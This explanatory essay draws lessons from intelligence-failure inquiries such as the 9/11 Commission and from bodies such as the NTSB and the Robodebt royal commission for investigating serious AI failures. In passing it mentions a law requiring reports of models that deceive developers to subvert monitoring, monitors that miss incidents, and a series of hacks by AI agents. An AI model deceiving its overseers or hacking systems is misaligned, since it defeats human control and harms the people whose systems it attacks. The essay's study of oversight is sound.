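# How to investigate serious AI failures: lessons from inquiries into intelligence failures

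## What post-incident inquiries do, and why intelligence inquiries bear on AI

A post-incident inquiry formally investigates what happened in a serious failure, why it happened and what should change. Governments set up such inquiries after rail crashes, hospital scandals, fires and wars, and since the 1940s they have also done so after intelligence failures. Serious AI failures now need the same kind of investigation, but investigators have far less experience with them.

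Britain had a record 27 public inquiries running or announced in January 2026. A minister sets up an inquiry, and an independent chair, usually a serving or retired judge, runs it. The minister also sets the written terms of reference, which define what the inquiry may examine and often set a deadline. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* reports that the barrister Jason Beer sums up an inquiry's job in three questions: what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and what can stop it happening again.

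Inquiries differ in their powers. A statutory inquiry in Britain can force people to testify and produce documents. An American commission can do the same if it has the power to issue subpoenas. A non-statutory inquiry depends on cooperation and cannot take evidence under oath. It has more freedom over its procedure, though, and the Institute for Government finds that statutory inquiries have taken twice as long on average.

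### Intelligence failures, AI incidents and near misses

In an intelligence failure, agencies miss, misjudge or fail to pass on what decision-makers need to know, though scholars have not settled on a definition. Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, complains that people now use the phrase even when the agencies gave warning and politicians ignored it, and doubts that such cases are failures of intelligence.

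The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied two intelligence failures for the US government, distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the plain sense, an estimate didn't match the facts. In the more demanding sense, the work fell short of what good intelligence should achieve with the information available. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) argues that American analysts made real errors about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, but that better analysis would have made them less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion. Investigators tend to confuse the two meanings, inferring a faulty method from an answer they know was wrong. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more predictable than it was. Someone investigating an AI failure could make the same mistake by treating harm alone as proof that the company was careless.

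The terms used for AI are newer. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, testing or use caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve only potential harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that other bodies draw the line elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events. The European Union's AI Act mainly requires reporting of harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, has a clause that also covers events in which nobody was hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens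 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

These definitions determine which events reach an investigator. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting as an issue that a US reporting system would have to settle.

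### The main intelligence inquiries

| Inquiry | What it examined | Who appointed it | Power to compel evidence | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor inquiries | Japan's surprise attack of 1941 | The President, the armed services and Congress, in turn | Varied; Congress's committee had it | 1942 to 1946 |
| Agranat Commission | Israel's surprise in the 1973 Yom Kippur War | Israel's government; the head of the Supreme Court chose the members | Yes | 1974 to 1975 |
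| Church Committee | Abuses by US intelligence agencies, including spying on Americans | US Senate | Yes | 1976 |
| 9/11 Commission | Al-Qaeda's attacks of 2001 | Congress and the President, by statute | Yes | 2004 |
| Senate Iraq report | US intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war | The Senate's own intelligence committee | Yes | 2004, later parts to 2008 |
| Silberman-Robb Commission | US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, chiefly Iraq's | President Bush | No | 2005 |
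| Hutton Inquiry | The death of David Kelly, a British weapons expert, in 2003 | UK government | No | 2004 |
| Butler Review | UK intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, chiefly Iraq's | UK government | No | 2004 |
| Chilcot Inquiry | Britain's part in the Iraq war | Prime Minister Gordon Brown | No | 2016 |

Two of these fit the definition of an intelligence failure only loosely. The Church Committee investigated the agencies' wrongdoing rather than a missed warning, and Lord Hutton investigated a man's death, though the central issue was how the government had presented its intelligence. Five of the nine concern Iraq, which skews the sample but also helps, because inquiries with different sponsors, powers and timetables examined much the same events. Of those five, only the Senate committee could compel anyone to give evidence.

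### When a reform counts as lasting

A lasting reform has to get through four stages:

1. Adopted: someone with authority accepts the change.
2. Implemented: the organisation puts it into practice.
3. Still operating: it works years later, after the people who introduced it have moved on.
4. Effective when next tested: it holds up when a similar situation comes round again.

Acceptance is the easiest of these to count, because governments announce it, but it is a poor guide to the rest. Two British ministers, Campbell and Thomas-Symonds (2025), conceded in a letter to a parliamentary committee that governments had too often accepted recommendations and then not implemented them. Acceptance is also uncommon. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025) cites a review of 29 British inquiries since 1994, which found that the authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations,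 about a fifth.

Counting the recommendations that organisations implemented is better, but it gives a call for more study the same weight as a proposal to make the CIA and the FBI share what they knew. In *9/11*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) reports what became of 340 proposals for reforming American intelligence published between 1991 and 2001. She found that 268 produced no action and that the agencies fully implemented only 35. Most of those 35 called for more study of the problem.

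The last stage is the one that matters to the public, and it is the hardest to observe because it requires another emergency. For example, an official report identified failings after the London bombings of 7 July 2005. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, said that nobody had adequately addressed those failings and that they occurred again on the night of the Manchester attack (quoted in Williams, 2026, *Public inquiries*).

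However, a new disaster does not by itself show that an earlier reform failed. Jervis expects intelligence failures to recur however good the agencies become, because adversaries hide things and change their minds. He also warns against studying only failures, since a factor that seems to explain them may be present in the successes too. Agencies do have successes. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The making of an intelligence failure*, David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, cites the head of MI5, Britain's security service, as saying that 31 late-stage terrorist plots were stopped in four years. The fair test of a reform is whether the same weakness came back, because a decade without a failure may be luck, and a new failure may have a cause that no earlier inquiry could have addressed.

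### Three tensions in every investigation

Anyone designing an inquiry has to choose when to hold it, what it is for and how to treat the people it questions. *The Three Tensions of Investigating Intelligence Failures* (2016), an article based on government inquiries in several countries, argues that each choice involves a trade-off.

An inquiry that starts immediately can draw on fresh memories and political attention, but it may conflict with a police investigation, making witnesses hold back for fear of incriminating themselves. An inquiry that waits can use opened archives and see how events played out, but by then people may have lost interest. The Chilcot inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion of Iraq, and Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, was most struck by how little of the result was new. Long inquiries can also outlast the leaders who set them up. McKee and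 colleagues note that Britain had five prime ministers between the launch and the end of the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire.

An inquiry can aim to assign blame or to find out what needs repair. The usual argument for leaving blame out is that witnesses who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to say little. But people who have been harmed want to know who was responsible, and an inquiry that declines to tell them may lose the public standing that gives its recommendations force. Williams puts truth ahead of both aims, because neither accountability nor lessons are possible without it. That ranking is persuasive, but it does not settle how to get the truth from someone who fears the consequences. Governments often avoid choosing between blame and repair, and inquiries begin without an agreed purpose.

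Inquiries range from adversarial, with lawyers and cross-examination, to collaborative. In Britain, the Hillsborough Independent Panel uncovered long-suppressed facts about the deaths of 97 football supporters without statutory powers. The inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system also began without such powers, but the government later converted it into a statutory inquiry, which shows that an inquiry can start with a gentler process and move to a tougher one.

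*The Three Tensions* adds that politics often makes the choices about timing and purpose harder. A government that made the disputed decisions benefits from a late report and a narrow question, while its opponents benefit from an early report and a broad question.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Intelligence agencies and AI companies both keep secrets for partly good reasons. Omand explains that targets who learn an agency's sources and methods can evade them. Similarly, a full account of how someone got past an AI system's safeguards would help others do the same. But both kinds of organisation can also use these reasons to withhold information that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders will struggle to tell when they are doing so.

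Few outsiders know enough to investigate an organisation's failures, and those who do have often worked for the organisation or need its permission to look. Jervis, for example, was already a consultant to the CIA when he wrote its post-mortem on the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. The report stayed classified for decades, and the CIA's review board had to clear the book in which he finally published it. He says the board cut nothing of substance, and there is no reason to doubt him, but the agency he was studying still controlled his access to the evidence and the release of his findings. An expert whom an AI company invites to examine its systems is in much the same position.

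Warnings in intelligence and AI also look alike. In August 2001, flight instructors in Minnesota told the FBI about a student who wanted to fly airliners but showed little interest in landing them. Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israeli army had obtained a Hamas attack plan, and according to Israeli media, senior officers explained away the signs. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that planners should not rely on getting an unmistakable signal. At AI companies, automated monitors raise more alerts than staff can easily check and still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

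The differences matter at least as much for anyone designing an inquiry. An intelligence agency belongs to the state, and a president or prime minister can order it to open its files. A private company can refuse unless a law says otherwise, and even new laws may not cover it. The Hillsborough Law, a bill before the British Parliament in 2026, would require public bodies and officials to assist inquiries, with possible criminal penalties, but would not extend that duty to other organisations.

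AI failures can also involve several companies, as in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developer builds the model, a different firm (the deployer) may put it to use, and a cloud provider may hold some of the records, so no single party can see every sign of harm, as Sidhu and colleagues observe. Intelligence agencies have also been notoriously bad at sharing information, but they answer to one government, while rival companies answer to their own shareholders and are bound by their contracts.

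AI investigators have one major advantage over intelligence inquiries. They can rerun a system on the same task many times with one instruction or safeguard changed, whereas nobody can replay the summer of 2001 to see what would have happened if one more memo had been delivered. Reruns supply the comparison Jervis found missing from most post-mortems, which assert a cause without looking at cases where it was absent. This matters most for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, because the error may have occurred many steps before the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator needs: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools.

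Investigators can rerun an AI failure exactly only if the old model, its instructions and the state of whatever tools it was using have been preserved. Gordon Brown announced the Chilcot Inquiry six years after the invasion of Iraq, and it still had an archive to read. Companies replace AI models within months, so an inquiry that started that late might find no system left to test. An order to preserve evidence therefore has to come in the first days, before anyone has settled the terms of reference. A repair to one model may also be obsolete before the report appears, so recommendations are more useful if they can carry over to the next model, such as changes to how the company tests its models or who can stop a release.

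### Four views of how to investigate

One proposal is a one-off public commission, set up after a disaster, with legal powers to compel evidence from every company involved. Another is a permanent investigation board that does not assign blame, modelled on those in aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts that in aviation, independent investigators and the separation of reporting from liability encourage people to speak. People who prioritise speed and technical depth prefer expert investigation by agreement with the company, and accept that the company then sets many of the terms. Sceptics argue that inquiries of any kind rarely fix what failed, and that the effort might do more good elsewhere.

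## The case for a one-off public commission with legal powers

Reform is hard in ordinary years because agencies resist changes that would reduce their staff or authority, interest groups back the agencies, and politicians gain little from the fight. A disaster makes the old arrangements unpopular, but politicians who want to act often don't know what to change or can't agree on it. A commission can give them a plan, and if its members are prominent and come from both main parties, either side can adopt it without seeming to give in to the other. Subpoenas let the commissioners see evidence that agencies or companies would prefer to withhold, and public hearings hold people's attention during the inquiry. Supporters argue that nothing else can do all of this before the public loses interest.

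The political scientist Jordan Tama gives an example in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that terrorists would probably attack Americans on American soil within 25 years, and proposed a homeland security agency. The press barely covered the report and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September changed the politics, Senator Joseph Lieberman called both men to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. By November 2002 the country had a Department of Homeland Security with about 180,000 employees.

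### The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission is the usual model for this view, although it almost didn't happen. The Bush administration at first opposed an independent inquiry, preferring to leave the matter to Congress's intelligence committees. Relatives of the dead lobbied Congress and publicly pressed the White House until it gave way in September 2002. Bush signed the law creating the commission in November, more than 14 months after the attacks. His first choice as chair, Henry Kissinger, resigned within weeks rather than name his consulting clients, and Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor of New Jersey, replaced him.

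Just Security, a law and policy website, surveyed six commissions created by Congress. Wright, who introduced the survey, argues that their appeal rests on legitimacy. Congress tried to secure legitimacy for the 9/11 Commission through its rules on membership and subpoenas. The President chose the chair, the Senate's Democratic leader chose the vice-chair, and the parties' leaders in the House and Senate chose two members each. No more than five of the ten members could belong to one party. Nobody who held federal, state or local office could serve, which excluded sitting members of Congress. A subpoena required either agreement between the chair and vice-chair or six members' votes, so neither party could issue one alone.

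The commission started with $3 million from Congress and eventually had about $15 million and some 80 staff. It heard 160 witnesses over 19 days of public hearings. It issued only three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three without going to court. Kean and the vice-chair, Lee Hamilton, later said that the threat of a subpoena was itself a strong incentive to cooperate. Even so, the White House spent months resisting access to the President's daily intelligence briefings before it accepted a compromise.

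The members also came to trust one another. When Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly blamed one of them, Jamie Gorelick, for failed counterterrorism policies in the Clinton years, the Republican commissioners defended her especially strongly. Slade Gorton, one of those Republicans, recalled that he and others decided against writing minority opinions because these would have weakened the report. All ten members signed it in July 2004, during a presidential election campaign.

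The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share information that might have exposed the plot. It proposed a director of national intelligence to lead all the agencies, and a national counterterrorism centre. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed these changes at first, but the public strongly supported them. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, less than five months after the report.

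The Act created the post of Director of National Intelligence to be the President's main intelligence adviser, make the agencies work as one enterprise, set common standards for their staff and oversee their budgets. It also established in law the National Counterterrorism Center, which Bush had set up by executive order that August. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 41 of the commission's major recommendations as fully or partly adopted.

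Congress's intelligence committees had already investigated the same attacks, so the two inquiries can be roughly compared. In Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, Tama writes that the committees uncovered important failings but split along party lines over who was to blame. Their report drew harsh dissents and little public support. The commission had more time and ran a long publicity campaign, so its party balance can't explain the whole difference. But the committees failed to agree even though Congress already had the power to compel evidence.

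Scholars judge the Act less favorably than the commission's admirers do, partly because they think Congress weakened it. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's work, Loch Johnson explains that lawmakers stripped the new director of meaningful authority over budgets and personnel after the Defense Department objected. Tama accepts that the director has been weaker than the commission wanted, but still credits the office with advancing cooperation and information sharing.

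The new post also started a rivalry, because the head of the CIA had been the President's chief intelligence adviser and now had a superior. In *The Future of Intelligence*, Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023) write that relations were difficult under the first two office-holders and better under their successors, but that full integration was still unfinished almost 20 years on. Zegart, in the same collection, argues that organisational weaknesses dating from the CIA's founding survived the upheaval after 9/11. Richard Betts says analysts' training has become much better since the Cold War, but he has no idea how anyone would measure whether it made their work more accurate.

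The new institutions were still operating two decades later, so the main reforms passed the first three stages of lasting reform. It is much less clear whether the institutions work when tested.

### Tama's study of 51 commissions

One famous success proves little about commissions in general. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He counted only temporary advisory panels that included at least one private citizen and had to report within four years.

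He measured their impact by checking whether the government had adopted each commission's main proposals, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one to five. In the chapter *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), he used statistical tests to identify factors associated with greater impact and added case studies of eight commissions on terrorism.

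Three conditions mattered:

- Crisis: commissions set up after a disaster or scandal achieved more than those set up in quiet times to promote a policy.
- Origin: commissions that the executive branch created achieved more than those Congress created, because they started faster and tended to be less polarised.
- Mandate: commissions with a narrow task achieved more than those with a broad one, because their members could agree more easily and campaign for fewer things.

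*Recipe for Success* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives Tama's averages. The government carried out about half of the recommendations from executive commissions formed after a crisis, and fully adopted around 31 percent of the recommendations from commissions formed without one.

Tama considers unity essential, because politicians take a unanimous report from people of different parties as a sign that a proposal is sound and safe to support. But more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous, including many that changed little, so unanimity may be necessary for influence but is not sufficient. He also found that most commissions owe their influence more to political credibility than to specialised knowledge. That helps to explain which commissions politicians listen to, but a panel of respected former governors could still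 misunderstand how an AI system failed.

The 9/11 Commission doesn't fit this pattern well. Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate, yet it had the highest impact rating of all, 4.61 against a median of 2.95. Tama argues that the size of the disaster, the members' unity and their persistent campaigning outweighed these disadvantages. This is plausible, but it means that governments can learn less about how to design a commission from the best-known example than its reputation suggests.

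The ratings are shaky. Some rest on only two interviews, and the median number of interviews is six. A terrorism commission that reported in 2000 scored 3.08, above the median score, even though the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next year and a half. Johnson thinks that the score of 2.78 for an intelligence commission he worked for does not reflect quiet changes inside the agencies. Tama replies that the officials he interviewed would have known about such changes.

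Tama's definition of success matters more. He counts a reform as a success once the government has adopted it, even if it later fails, because a commission has usually closed by then and can't control what follows. By this definition, the panel on the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa succeeded because it led to more money for embassy security. As Erik Dahl points out in the roundtable, it did not change how Americans saw the terrorist threat, and the 9/11 attacks followed three years later. Zegart found less success, partly because she counted only reforms that were implemented and partly because she studied a decade without a major crisis. Tama's study is good evidence that a crisis helps a commission get its proposals accepted, but it provides little evidence about whether the reforms last.

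### How much the legal powers add

The Silberman-Robb Commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had no power to compel evidence. Bush created it in 2004 mainly to relieve political pressure before an election, and critics expected little. Its members agreed unanimously on 74 proposals. White House adviser Frances Townsend then met repeatedly with agency heads and pushed them to carry out the proposals they disliked. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch, which its director had opposed, and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Officials told Tama that neither change would have happened without the commission.

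This case weakens the argument for subpoenas, but only where the President already controls the organisations under investigation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, had to investigate private firms. According to its chairman, the credit-rating agency Moody's began producing documents only after it received a subpoena. An inquiry into an AI company would be more like the financial crisis inquiry.

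The financial commission also shows that subpoena power achieves little alone. Democratic leaders appointed six of its members, who all approved the final report, and Republican leaders appointed four, who all dissented. Congress had not asked for recommendations, and it passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010, the year before the report came out. Although the commission got its evidence, it had almost no effect on the law. Besides legal powers, a commission on AI would need balanced appointments and a deadline early enough for people to act on its report.

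### Robodebt

Australia has used this kind of inquiry to investigate an automated system. Between 2015 and 2020 its Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by dividing a person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six. The calculation would show A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and officials would demand money back. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* includes an estimate from the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, that the scheme caused severe distress to more than 400,000 people.

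In August 2022, after a court had found the scheme unlawful, a new Labor government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead a royal commission. An Australian royal commission can summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence on oath, and people who refuse can face prosecution. Holmes reported within 11 months, in July 2023.

She found serious failings in the public service and in the institutions that should have stopped the scheme. In its response, the Australian Government drew on her finding that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" well before it ended. Officials targeted most of the victims after that point. A purely technical investigation could have quickly shown that averaging produces false debts, but it took sworn evidence and internal documents to establish why officials had carried on.

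The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 56 numbered recommendations and one unnumbered proposal, to repeal a freedom-of-information exemption for cabinet documents. Many of the recommendations concern legal advice, such as that a department proposing a new policy should state whether it needs a change in the law, and that lawyers should not leave awkward advice in draft. Two deal directly with automation. The commission asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with the rules and algorithms open to independent experts, and to consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated systems.

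The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to its *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. About a year later, it reported in its *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* that it had fully implemented 28. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, reported that it had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations it was responsible for, though an independent body was still checking 11 of them.

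Work has continued, so half is the minimum, but important recommendations have taken much longer. In September 2025, the Australian Greens' *Labor leaves Robodebt victims without justice while welfare harms continue* (2025) still listed the six-year limit on recovering debts as outstanding. The Greens are a rival party with a reason to find fault, but the report plainly recommended the limit, and they had to introduce a bill to pursue it. The framework for automated decisions was also slow. In July 2026, three years after the report, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead new regulation. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill in September 2026, which OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists as still before parliament.

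Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reported that the government would resume some of its harshest automated welfare penalties in late October. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of computer errors and failures to apply social security policy properly. The employment department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions. These faults suggest that the lesson of Robodebt had not spread across the government. They don't prove that the Robodebt reforms failed where Services Australia applied them, because the penalties belong to a related but separate scheme under a different department.

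### Softened findings, early closing and slow starts

A drawback of seeking a unanimous report is that members may leave out whatever they can't agree on. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to review American cyber defence, aimed for consensus. One of its members, Samantha Ravich, said commissioners weighed whether a divisive subject was worth including if dissents would give critics something to exploit. Paul Pillar, a former CIA official, criticises the 9/11 Commission more harshly, saying it played to politics and mostly served to blame the intelligence agencies.

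Supporters can answer that blunt findings often don't lead to action either. In the late 1960s the Kerner Commission on urban riots blamed white institutions for creating and maintaining the ghetto. Its report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy. Supporters can also argue that a commission can separate its facts from its advice. The 9/11 Commission's staff published statements of their findings during the hearings, so the public had much of the evidence before the members negotiated the final text. An AI commission could go further and release its test results and timeline without a vote, while still seeking agreement on what should change.

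Commissions also close before anyone carries out their advice. A commission's authority depends partly on being temporary, since its members have no office to protect, but once it closes, nobody has a duty to press the government to act. The 9/11 commissioners continued as private campaigners and issued report cards. The Solarium commission went further by drafting laws for 54 of its 82 initial recommendations, and a successor project at FDD has assessed progress every year. The government had wholly or partly implemented 58 percent of the recommendations within two years, and about three-quarters after five.

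That is an impressive result for a commission that was not set up in response to a crisis, although the project that tracks the recommendations also campaigns for them. But the commission gave up some independence to achieve it. Four commissioners were sitting members of Congress, whose committee seats helped get the proposals into law, and others worked for the executive branch. The 9/11 Commission's rules, which were meant to keep that inquiry independent, would have barred all of them. In an AI inquiry, officials who had approved a system or promoted the industry could end up judging their own decisions.

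The slow start is a more serious problem for AI than either of these, because the evidence may not survive a delay as long as the 9/11 Commission's. A legislature could pass a law in advance that sets the appointment rules, subpoena powers and a duty to preserve evidence, and leave only the decision to activate the commission until after a disaster. This would keep the advantages of a one-off commission and remove much of the delay. It would also let the parties agree on fair appointments before either knew whom the findings would hurt.

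### Calls for public inquiries into AI

Legislators have started to investigate AI through their own committees. In October 2026, the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). At the first session, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned senior officials and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body.

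The committee plans to keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work finish, and to track its recommendations and companies' promises. That deals with early closing better than a temporary commission does. But the inquiry covers AI safety in general, so it has no single failure to reconstruct, and its task is much broader than the ones Tama found most effective.

At a hearing on 2 December 2026, US House Democrats promised to launch investigations from January. The journalist Derek Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that they were responding to a series of hacks by AI agents over the previous six months, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Representative Maxwell Frost argued that companies testing such models must also secure the systems they run them on. Republicans at the hearing were warier. Eric Burlison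 asked where existing laws fell short, and warned that if a regulation takes two or three years to write, the technology may have changed by the time it is ready.

These investigations could begin much sooner than a new commission. But if the parties divide over them as they did at the hearing, the investigations may repeat the experience of Congress's 9/11 inquiry. There was some agreement at the hearing on what to investigate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit group, urged Congress to use existing laws and told the committee that the hacks resulted from human decisions about test environments, credentials and supervision. To find out why people made those decisions, investigators will need their testimony and internal messages as well as the models' logs.

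## The case for a permanent investigation board that does not assign blame

A congressional committee investigating a hack by an AI agent has to find people who can read the agent's logs, work out which records to request and negotiate access with each company. A permanent board would have done most of this before the hack. It would have investigators on call who had worked on similar failures, and the law could already require companies to report failures to the board, preserve evidence and give investigators access.

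Supporters also expect witnesses to tell a permanent board more of the truth if its purpose is prevention. "No blame" means only that the board doesn't decide who is legally at fault. It still explains what caused a failure, which may involve describing a person's errors or a company's bad decisions.

A permanent board can notice the same weakness in several smaller disasters, while a one-off commission sees only one. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has around 400 staff. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB began 242 domestic investigations that year and adopted 1,436 reports. Few of those accidents would have justified their own commission.

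### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s, because the board often has to criticise that department's agencies. The President appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may come from one party.

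After an accident, an airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. A team on rotating duty can leave for the site within hours. One investigator takes charge, and specialists lead groups on subjects such as engines, air traffic control and human performance. Investigators can inspect property and records, and the board can issue subpoenas. If the Attorney General concludes that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the FBI takes the lead.

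The NTSB can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites organisations with relevant knowledge to take part as "parties". These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the unions. Their engineers work in specialist groups under an NTSB leader and see evidence as it comes in, so a manufacturer can start fixing a dangerous part straight away. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they can't release information about the investigation without permission. They may propose conclusions, but the board writes its own without their help.

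This arrangement gives a company that may face lawsuits a place inside the investigation. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, warned that such conflicts of interest could compromise the board's work and urged it to use more independent experts. The NTSB does discipline parties. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, after Tesla publicly blamed the driver. Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed an open case with reporters. The NTSB can take these steps because it can still demand evidence from a company that it has shut out.

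The board publishes its evidence in a public docket, often months before it decides on a cause. The docket includes investigators' factual reports, which contain no conclusions, along with interview transcripts, photographs and test results. The board may also hold a hearing. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it took evidence for 33 hours over three days. Some material stays private. For example, the law forbids the board to release cockpit voice recordings, but the board can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly publish a timeline of an attack but withhold the exact text that got past a model's safeguards.

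The board's staff draft a report, and its members debate it and vote at a public meeting. Their statement of probable cause can include contributing factors as well as the immediate error. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board traced the accident to four bolts that were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. A permanent board starts quickly, but its investigations can still take more than a year. This one took 17 months, and the one into the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge took 20.

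The board can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. It did so less than two months after the collision near Washington, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. In 2025 it made 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent. It can't force anyone to follow them, but the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days and the board publicly tracks the responses.

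People suing for damages can't use the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Investigators may also testify about the facts they found, but may not give opinions about the cause. An injured passenger therefore gets much of the evidence but has to prove fault separately. Regulators and prosecutors can run their own investigations at the same time. The NTSB can avoid assigning blame partly because other bodies handle it, and an AI board would need similar bodies to do so.

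### The Uber self-driving crash

The NTSB has already investigated a death involving an experimental AI system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. The following account comes from the board's 2019 report and accompanying documents.

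The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't detect that she was crossing in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

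The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and it hit her at about 39 miles per hour. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the others.

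The NTSB also asked why nobody in the car had intervened. Vasquez had been watching a television programme on a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had removed the second operator from each car, leaving one person to watch a system that usually worked. Managers seldom checked the video from inside the cars, and the company's self-driving unit had no safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The board decided in November 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. One of its six recommendations was that federal regulators require companies to submit the then voluntary safety assessments before testing on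 public roads.

Uber took part in the NTSB's investigation as a party and made changes long before the report came out. It put a second operator back in its cars, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's system on. Uber's cooperation is good evidence for the NTSB's method, since the company helped investigators who went on to criticise it severely. But Uber had strong reasons to cooperate anyway, because the crash had halted its testing and the board could have demanded the data.

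The case also shows that a no-blame board has little control over who gets blamed. In March 2019, eight months before the board reached its conclusions, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had traced the death to decisions throughout the company, but the courts punished only the operator in the car. Supporters can fairly reply that the public would have known much less about the company's part in the death without the board.

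### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, and the department did so in February 2022. Its members were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and experts from companies and research groups, all of whom kept their other jobs.

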